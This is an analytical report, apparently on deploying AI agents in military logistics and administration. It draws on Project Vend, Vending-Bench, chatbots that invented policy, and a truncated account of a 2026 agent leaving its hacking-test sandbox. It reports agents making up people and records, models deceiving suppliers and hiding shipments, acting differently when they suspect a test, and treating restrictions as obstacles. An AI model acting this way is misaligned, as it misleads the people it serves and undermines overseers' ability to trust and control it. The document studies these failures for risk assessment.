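A long window for undoing an action can also delay the action itself. Railway avoids this by removing a deleted volume from the customer's view at once and delaying only the final erasure, which requires little more than disk space. Armed forces can do the same with files and databases. But a 48-hour window for ammunition would require waiting 48 hours before sending it, which would also delay every correct order by two days.

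### Military actions by undo window

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. There must be a full record of its earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. Many military actions fail the third condition because orders are meant to get other people to act.

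The windows below are rough judgements, and they vary a great deal with the unit and the situation.

| Action | Undo window | What reversal takes | What is lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft plan | Until someone acts on it, often hours or days | Reopening an earlier version | Staff time, and possibly later edits |
| Supply order | Until the depot ships it | A cancellation; after that, turning the trucks round or sending a second load | Fuel, truck space and time, while the unit goes without |
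| Sent message | Until the first recipient reads it, perhaps seconds | A correction that reaches everyone who got the original | Whatever recipients did in between; any secret in it, for good |
| Network change | As long as the old settings exist and someone can reach the equipment | Reloading the settings, if necessary by hand on site | Communications or sensor data during the outage |
| Troop movement | Until the unit sets off; after that, only a partial reversal | A new order and a march back | Fuel, rest, surprise, perhaps the position it left |
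| Weapon release | None for a shell; until shortly before impact for some guided weapons | A command to abort or divert, if the weapon can receive one | After impact, nothing brings back lives |

Even the draft plan can be hard to restore without losing other work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a legitimate later edit, and then restored the saved original. This erased the later edit in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. If several headquarters cells work on one plan all night, restoring the ten o'clock version removes the agent's mistake and everything the logistics officers have added since. Crane's customers had a similar problem, because any bookings they had entered over the weekend were in the old backup and not in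 Friday's database.

Civilian experience is most likely to be misleading about messages. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible, including sending an email to a customer. But much of that sample was software engineering, where programmers routinely keep every earlier version of their work, while much of what a military staff produces is meant to be sent. As long as agents only draft messages, the staff can fix the agents' errors before anything goes out. If agents begin to transmit orders themselves, the irreversible share will probably be well above 0.8%.

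A bad network change can lock out the people who need to reverse it, for example by cutting the connection they would use to log in. Waghmare and Sufi class changes to access, availability or the physical world as "hard to recover" and suggest that a person approve each one. That definition covers both network changes and troop movements. Waghmare and Sufi put irreversible actions in a separate class and would never let an agent take them autonomously. That class includes both an email to a stranger and a missile strike, so a commander can't use it to judge how bad an error would be. They likewise don't want reversibility to replace judgements of severity.

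A strike can't be undone once nobody can recall the weapon, but there may have been several earlier chances to correct the error behind it. For example, at noon an officer can correct a wrong grid reference in a draft target list as easily as a spelling mistake. By two o'clock three units have read it in an order, and correcting it means reaching all three. By three a shell is in flight toward the wrong location. Each handover leaves less time to fix the error, so it is easiest to correct in the draft. An agent that speeds up the handovers leaves less time at every stage, and people would have to notice errors faster to compensate.

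A fully reversible error can also do permanent harm if it disables something during combat. Suppose an agent tidying up a network applies the wrong setting to the link between a radar and an air defence battery. An operator notices after six minutes and restores the link in two, with no data lost. If a missile arrives during those eight minutes, the crew may not see it in time, and restoring the link can't undo any resulting deaths.

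In peacetime that would take very bad luck. If missiles arrived at random, once every ten days on average, the chance of one arriving during a given eight-minute loss of the radar link would be about 1 in 1,800. But an enemy who can tell that the link is down can choose to attack then.

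## Project Vend, Vending-Bench and military supply

The agents at Replit and PocketOS did their damage with single commands, but an agent that runs a shop can fail over weeks, through many small decisions about what to stock, what to charge and whom to believe. Supplying an army involves similar decisions about what to stock and whom to believe. The best-documented AI-run shops come from Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI agents. Andon Labs also built a simulated shop, Vending-Bench, where it can run the same test many times.

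### Claudius's first month

For about a month in 2025, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the experiment, calls the agent Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices, talk to customers over Slack (a workplace messaging service) and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

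Claudius did some of the job well. When asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products, and it refused orders for harmful items. But it lost money. For a time it told customers to pay a Venmo account that it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. Staff began ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes that it would sell for less than it had paid.

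Claudius also gave discounts to people who pressed for them. One employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An officer who corrects an agent in conversation and gets a sensible reply shouldn't assume that the correction will last.

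The oddest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. After a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service and wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it said it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius went back to normal afterwards. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

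In a supply office, Project Vend's invented employee, Sarah, would be a bigger problem than the agent's claim that it would deliver products in person wearing a blazer and red tie. No planner would act on that claim, but a note that Sarah has confirmed Thursday's delivery looks like every other note in the file, and a planner might well send trucks to meet the delivery.

### New procedures and a CEO

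The December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, in which the shop did much better. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and a browser let Claudius check prices and delivery times on suppliers' websites. Claudius could also collect payment from customers before placing an order. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay for anything, which forced it to go to a human before each purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

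Anthropic counts required procedures among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic later required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic. A military unit would benefit from the same change, because it plans around the date it expects supplies such as fuel to arrive.

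Anthropic writes of "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it did this through written instructions in the prompt. Lemkin's code freeze was also a written instruction, and it failed. The freeze may have failed where the shop's procedure worked because it was a "never" rule, which models tend to break as a conversation grows longer, while the procedure was an "always" rule.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the procedures. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the prompts over the same months and did not report a trial of the old model with the new procedures. The customers had also begun to tire of haggling. Still, the procedures plausibly helped, because the checks addressed a known cause of the losses, quoting a price before finding out the cost.

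Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it, as a discount would. A supervisor who tracked only discounts would have judged Seymour a success. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour.

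Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, which is a problem for any plan to have agents check other agents. They sometimes spent the night sending each other messages about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, did better. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division between that agent's job and Claudius's.

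### Persistent customers

The new procedures covered prices and delivery dates, but Claudius's customers made requests that raised other issues. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Another employee then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the deal. Seymour had looked up wholesale prices and the proposal's arithmetic was correct, but no procedure required it to check whether the contract was legal.

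When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum.

Claudius was just as easy to mislead about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, an employee said their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Seymour.

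Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test an agent in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that it went bankrupt after the reporters talked it into giving away its whole inventory. The Journal reported that a reporter also forged board minutes suspending the CEO agent's powers, and that the agents accepted them.

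Anthropic's staff and the reporters were trying to break the shop, so their success rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would succeed. But Andon Labs saw the same weakness in its other shops. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the company's agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit even though staff often intervened.

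### How Vending-Bench works and why runs derailed

Vending-Bench came before the office shop, which Anthropic and Andon Labs set up to see how the simulated results carried over to the real world. A single shop can't show whether its failures were typical, but in the simulation Andon Labs' founders gave the same business to nine models, five times each. As Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, describe it, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email and has a sub-agent put the goods in the machine. Another model writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula decides how many of each item customers buy each day, roughly as follows:

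**daily sales = base sales × price effect × day and weather effect × variety effect**

The price effect shrinks as the price rises above a reference price for the item. The variety effect raises sales for a good selection, but too many products can cut sales by up to half. The software then adds random noise and caps sales at the stock in the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, meaning its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods.

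Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average in early 2025, at $2,218. One person, who played for five hours without preparation, finished with $844. Four of the nine models ended with less than $500 on average, so they would have done better to pay the fee for a month and then stop. Even Sonnet's results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing.

Most failed runs went wrong in the same way. A supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent could have waited a few hours or checked the inventory again, but it usually looked for another explanation and rarely recovered.

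In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent responded to this error by declaring the business closed. The simulation kept charging $2 a day, and the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, too early, and concluded that its supplier had cheated it. It escalated its demands until it gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. OpenAI's o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

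Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because their memory filled up. Each model could see only the most recent part of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes. But Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and in a separate test, agents with more memory did worse. A single wrong belief about a delivery seems to have done more harm than the amount of text in memory.

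### Higher scores and new failures in 2026

These results are now history. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs the business for a full simulated year and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late or never come, and customers demand refunds. The agent again starts with $500. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these averages:

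| Model | Multiple of starting money | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 times | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29 times | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 times | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 times | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 times | $9,235 |

Even the lowest of these averages is many times the starting money, so a current model should not be expected to collapse over a late delivery. Models still have room to improve. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best score. That figure is an estimate, and the one person who played the original version was an unprepared beginner.

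Claudius had been too generous, but as scores rose, Andon Labs began to report that newer models often cheat. In the September tests, Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes earlier games in which several agents competed. Across six of them, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, and in one it reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won.

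The goal probably explains much of the change. Andon Labs told the agents in these games to make more money than their rivals, and their only way to report a problem was an email address that sent automatic replies. A military supply agent would have a different target, such as the share of requests filled on time, but it could meet that dishonestly too. It could mark a request as filled after sending half the parts, or hide a surplus in case it needed the stock later.

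Simulations may also mislead when an agent suspects that it is being tested. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th after spending much of the simulated year suspecting that it was in a test. It recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trick, and placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Armed forces test new tools in exercises, where messages often carry the word "exercise" in the heading. If an agent works differently when it suspects a test, its record in exercises may not show how it will behave in a war.

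### Andon Labs' later shops

Andon Labs has also moved from fridges to larger businesses. In Stockholm, it gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and control of a café. Early reports were good, as the title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent runs each of these businesses, with sub-agents for purchasing, customers and logistics. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

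Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, has done worse. Its agent, Luna, started with $100,000 in the spring of 2026 and had $60,000 left by September. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, found the shop empty on a sunny weekday, with little worth buying and revenue far below the cost of running the AI. Some of the spending may have been the normal cost of opening a shop, but the reporter's description of the stock suggests that Luna had misjudged demand. Some early entries in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up and run real businesses, had similar results. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

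Human staff at Andon Market also correct Luna's mistakes. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. A soldier who gets a pointless instruction from a supply agent may have less freedom to ignore it, especially if it comes as an order.

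### Military logistics agents so far

Armed forces used AI in logistics long before language models. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, US planners used a scheduling program called DART to work out how to move up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. It produced plans in hours instead of weeks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that the savings repaid everything it had spent on AI over thirty years. DART could produce a bad schedule if given bad data, but nobody could persuade it to give them special treatment.

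Predicting when parts will fail has been harder. GAO reported in 2022 that the US military services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance after two decades of trying, and did not consistently track its results. Predictive maintenance also relies mostly on sensor data and statistics, not on language models.

The language-model tools have a smaller role than Claudius had. Officers still make the decisions when they use US Transportation Command's cable-sorting bot and AI-written daily summary. The command reported the time saved, which doesn't show how often the summary was wrong. Public accounts of agents that order military supplies by themselves are hard to find, so for now the shops are better evidence of what such agents would do.

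### Ordering parts and confirming delivery

To order a part in the US military, a supply clerk enters its 13-digit stock number, the quantity, a priority and a six-character code that identifies the unit. An agent could easily fill in these fields, but it could also invent an entry, as Claudius invented the Venmo account. Software can reject a stock number that doesn't exist, but it can't easily catch a real number for the wrong part, or another unit's code on an otherwise correct order. This failure is likely to recur, but armed forces can make it rarer. They can have the software fill in the unit's code so that the agent can't invent one, and they can prevent many wrong stock numbers by making the agent choose from the parts list for a particular vehicle.

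Many Vending-Bench runs failed because the agent treated an expected delivery date as a delivery, and an agent managing military supplies could make much the same mistake. US supply records distinguish between an order the depot is processing, one it has shipped and one the unit has received. An agent that confused these would report parts as in stock while they were still on a ship. Judging by their scores, newer models handle late deliveries much better. It would still be sensible to add an order to the stock count only once its receipt is recorded, because this rule is easy to apply and works with any model.

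People make this mistake too. In the Gulf War, for which DART did the scheduling, US forces shipped about 40,000 containers and had to open more than half of them to learn what was inside. Units that couldn't trace their orders placed them again, which added to the pile. In Sonnet's most profitable Vending-Bench run, the agent similarly ordered new goods when the machine ran low, although it had plenty in storage. If agents replace clerks who have no reliable record of what has arrived, the agents will probably over-order too, and faster.

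### Forecasting rare demand

Demand is easy to learn when running a vending machine. In its best run, Sonnet recorded selling six or seven cans of Red Bull a day, and more at weekends, and it had new figures every morning. Many military parts are ordered far less often. Suppose a battalion needs a certain part once every two years on average, at random times. The chance of no orders in a given year is exp(−0.5), or about 61%. An agent that forecasts from last year's orders would usually find none and might stop stocking the part, and the battalion would discover the shortage only when a vehicle broke down.

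Demand also changes suddenly when fighting starts, so a good forecast depends on knowing the operational plan. Luna chose stock poorly for its shop in San Francisco, which suggests that an agent might also misjudge what a military unit needs. This is weak evidence about spare parts, however, because Luna had to guess what strangers might like, whereas a supply officer knows which vehicles the unit has.

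### Priorities in place of prices

Claudius's pricing mistakes mostly would not recur in military supply, because units generally pay a standard price that the supplying agency sets centrally. An agent buying from companies could still overpay, or lie to suppliers as the newer Vending-Bench agents did.

But prices also decide who gets scarce goods, and armed forces need another way to allocate them. The US system combines two judgements into a priority from 1 to 15. Higher authorities rate the importance of each unit, and the unit rates the urgency of its need. A unit can't raise its own importance rating, but it can exaggerate the urgency. In the Gulf War, so much cargo was marked high priority that the label no longer helped anyone sort it.

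An agent that gives in to insistent customers would make this worse. If 90 units asked to move up the queue and the agent was as lenient as Seymour Cash, which approved eight requests for each one it refused, it would upgrade 80 of them. Those 80 would compete mainly with one another, much as before, and the main losers would be the ten it refused and any units that never asked. Claudius's unjustified discounts lost the shop a few dollars each, whereas an unjustified priority takes parts from another unit, whose officers may not know why their delivery is late.

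Military requesters would have better reasons to insist than the Project Vend customers who wanted cheap tungsten. Most would believe their need was urgent, and some would outrank the agent's supervisor. An enemy with access to the messages could also pose as a requester. The Vending-Bench results suggest that if each battalion had its own agent competing for the same stock, some agents might exaggerate the number of broken vehicles.

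Most civilian tests don't include this conflict. *AutoVend* (2026) tests how an agent's performance changes with the size of the operation, and notes that many earlier benchmarks cover only one machine or shop. Of the benchmarks it lists, the closest is E-Commerce Bench, where up to four online stores share a warehouse. A military version would need units with competing claims, some of them false, and a score that counted the harm to units at the back of the queue.

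The procedure that helped Claudius could help here too. The agent could be required to check how many of the unit's vehicles are out of action, and which other units are waiting for the same part, before it answers a request for higher priority. Software could also withhold the highest priorities until an officer approves them. The US Army already expects commanders or their representatives to review their units' most urgent requests, but these reviewers naturally want their own units' parts first. Approval would be a better check if it came from someone responsible for both the requesting unit and the units that would have to wait.

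## Customer-service bots that invented policy

Unlike the agents that ran shops, a bot that answers questions about rules does harm mostly when people believe its wrong answers. Bots at an airline, a software company and a city government all misstated rules, and people acted on the answers from at least two of the bots. Armed forces have far more rules, and their staff can already use chatbots on platforms such as GenAI.mil.

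### Air Canada's refund rule

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline had reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and its chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which correctly stated that the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the refund within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

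Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and mostly won. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

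Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded $650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

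Lawyers disagreed about how much the decision mattered. Barry Sookman (2024), who writes on Canadian technology law, called it a milestone, though an incremental one. Hedley, in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

The case is also weak evidence about language models. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The false rule may have been a stock reply that the airline wrote badly or forgot to update.

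### Cursor's one-device rule

There is no such doubt about Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS was using when it lost its database. In April 2025, a year before that deletion, Cursor's users found that switching between computers logged them out. When one of them wrote to customer support, a bot named "Sam" replied by email that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek. Cursor had no such rule.

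According to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), the user posted the answer on Reddit and Hacker News, and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed. Cursor cofounder Michael Truell apologised. The logouts apparently came from a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections (Slashdot, *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*). Cursor fixed the bug, refunded the user and began labelling AI-written support emails.

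Sam's rule was plausible because many software companies limit the number of devices, and such a limit would have caused exactly these logouts. It also gave customers a reason to stop reporting a real fault. Similarly, a mechanic who asks a chatbot about a vibration and reads that it is within limits may stop looking for the worn bearing.

Cursor kept using automated support. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025 Truell was saying AI handled roughly 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees.

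### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 and promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. The following March, reporters found that the chatbot's answers permitted several illegal practices, including employers taking a share of workers' tips, shops refusing cash, and landlords turning away tenants with housing vouchers (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). Offenhartz (2024) tried further questions for *New York City's AI chatbot* and got answers that also permitted firing a worker who complained about sexual harassment and serving cheese that a rat had bitten.

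At least one of the correct rules was on the city's own website. According to Quartz, the site explains that refusing tenants because of rental assistance has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. The bot either failed to find this rule or failed to use it.

The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, but when The Markup asked the bot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online, and the city improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the questions it would take. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February. The city closed it to save money, almost two years after the first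 reports of illegal advice.

### Why a model makes up a rule

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented answers to the way companies train and test models. Training on large amounts of text teaches a model patterns, but some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

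A company's rules are arbitrary in much the same way. Someone who knows how airlines work still can't infer whether a particular airline gives passengers 30 or 90 days to claim a refund. But a model has been trained on many refund policies, so it can easily write a sentence that looks like one.

It could still answer "I don't know". Most tests discourage that, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points, and that a guess has a chance *p* of being right:

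**expected score of a guess = p − k × (1 − p)**

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and admitting ignorance scores zero, then guessing raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right, *p*, is greater than k / (1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of nine points, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state such a threshold. An armed force choosing a chatbot could do the same in its own tests, and set a much higher penalty for wrong answers about maintenance limits than for wrong answers about leave.

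When a rule is missing, an agent can base its guess on an outdated document. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models each build customer-support agents from a company's internal documents. The agents all ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one version, the researchers deleted the clause naming the team that handles exports of audit logs. An agent should then have left the team field alone or passed the ticket to a human. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every one of these tickets. They sent the requests to a team named only in a note marked as no longer applicable, and assured customers that the request had gone to the right place.

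### Retrieval and the errors it leaves

The usual remedy is retrieval. Software searches approved documents for passages relevant to the question and gives those passages to the model with an instruction to answer from them. The model no longer has to rely on what it learned in training, and the user gets a source to check.

According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot for public guidance, first filters the guidance to favour current, authoritative pages, then splits each page into sections that keep their headings. It searches these sections by meaning instead of exact wording, so a question about "getting money back" can find a page about refunds. It then ranks the results partly by document type. The model has to cite the pages it uses and should give a partial answer where the guidance is incomplete. A separate check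 examines the answer before the user sees it.

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Many of the answers counted as inaccurate covered only part of the question. The bot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

Leaving out a rule can do as much harm as inventing one. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British tax charity, asked the GOV.UK chatbot whether somebody who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, and the bot said no. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) explains that tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. The group's own small test suggested that the bot's accuracy on tax questions was below 90%.

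*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured more directly how often models invent answers. The study generated documents from a database of known facts and asked some questions the documents did not answer, so any specific answer had to be made up. With about 24,000 words of documents, the best of 35 models invented an answer 1.19% of the time, and other strong models did so 5–7% of the time. With about 150,000 words, every model tested did so more than 10% of the time.

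All of these models had downloadable weights, and most are now old, so the best current models may do better. But a model can be good at finding facts and still invent them. Qwen3 235B got about 90% of all the questions right on the shorter documents but made up answers to more than 20% of the unanswerable ones. A buyer would not notice this by testing a chatbot only on questions that the manual answers.

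Errors are much more common when the agent has to carry out a whole task. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated bank customers, with about 700 documents on products and procedures. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. The best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks. When agents were given exactly the documents they needed, the best score was still 39.7%. The average task needed more than nine tool calls, so these results don't give an error rate for single answers, but they do show that trouble finding the right documents explained less than half of the failures.

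Agents also often fail to read the policies they need. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of healthcare administration, found that agents opened on average only 29.3% of the policies a task required, and that some entered information that contradicted a policy they had opened. Agents can also reach the right result without following the rules. On government-benefits tasks in *CXBench* (2026), they reached the correct outcome 84% of the time but did so by the required process only 4% of the time.

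Outdated rules cause errors too, especially if they stay in the collection. Devanathan and colleagues also simulated an airline with more than 10,000 documents, whose policies changed over time. Agents that searched the original documents did 11 to 13 points worse on changed rules than on new ones. The gap was only 3 to 7 points for agents that used rewritten notes, where the new rule had replaced the old. When customers politely asked for an exception, roughly nine in ten agents made payments the customers were not owed, often even though the correct rule was in their files.

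### Military rules, and who answers for a wrong one

Questions about entitlements are the closest military equivalent of Moffatt's. A soldier who is moving to a new base might ask a chatbot whether the army will pay to ship a second car, then pay the shipper and have the claim refused. The soldier may be worse off than Moffatt was, because the US Supreme Court held in 1990 that wrong advice from an official could not entitle someone to money that Congress had not authorised. In that case, Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder on a disability pension, had asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office gave him an out-of-date rule, and he lost six months of payments. The office made this mistake without AI, so a chatbot should be compared with real personnel offices, not perfect ones.

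Other wrong answers may never lead to a complaint. A soldier who is wrongly told that an allowance doesn't apply may not claim it. An officer who is wrongly told that they have authority to approve a purchase may not learn of the mistake until an audit. Cursor's error came out within days because annoyed customers compared their experiences in public, which soldiers are less free to do.

Maintenance limits are more dangerous because a mechanic can act on the answer within minutes. Suppose a mechanic asks for the tightening limit of a rotor bolt, and the bot retrieves the figure for an older version of the helicopter. The number looks reasonable, so the mechanic uses it, and no one may notice the error until the part fails. A customer can sue over a bad answer, but US service members mostly can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service.

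Rules of engagement govern when troops may use force. They combine standing rules with additions for a particular operation, and the additions are often secret, so a chatbot on an ordinary network might hold only the general rules. Like the support agents with the deleted clause, it would then be missing a rule, and it might fill the gap with a restriction or permission from an earlier operation. A soldier at a checkpoint is unlikely to ask it, but a staff officer drafting the card that soldiers carry might well, and one wrong line on that card could reach a whole battalion.

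Armed forces have an advantage over Cursor, whose customers had no rulebook to check Sam's claim against. Military rules are written down and numbered, and a US Army regulation names the office responsible for it and who may approve exceptions. Software can require a chatbot to quote the paragraph it relies on and reject the answer if those words are not in the current edition, which would have blocked Sam's email. Devanathan and colleagues used a similar check in their grading to stop a model from crediting agents with rules they didn't have.

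It would not have blocked the answer about the sister's house if the bot had quoted a real sentence but left out the exception. Keeping only the current edition also has a drawback, because a claim for last year's travel may depend on last year's rule. A link to the right page protects only people who read that page, as Moffatt's case shows.

When the documents don't answer a question, the bot could name the responsible office instead. That works well for a question about leave that can wait until Monday. It may not help a mechanic at two in the morning with a helicopter due to fly at six, who may be asking the chatbot because nobody at that office is answering the phone.

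If the mechanic then acts on a wrong answer, it is less clear who is responsible than in the Air Canada case. Rivers held the company to what its website said, while LITRG warns British taxpayers that they are still responsible for following the tax rules. Armies traditionally hold a commander responsible for everything the unit does, but a battalion commander probably chose neither the chatbot nor the documents behind it. An army could hold whoever runs the chatbot responsible for its answers, as Rivers did with Air Canada. If it instead holds the mechanic responsible, as in the British tax example, it has to allow time to check the manual, which would use up most of the time saved by asking the chatbot.

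## Agents that acted outside their assigned task in 2026

The chatbots that invented rules were doing their assigned job badly. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which agents did skilled work that nobody had assigned, often on other organisations' computers. The companies were testing their models or using them internally, and no armed force was using the agents. The cases matter for military use because the agents treated restrictions as obstacles to get around.

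### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to cut it off from the internet and other agents. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

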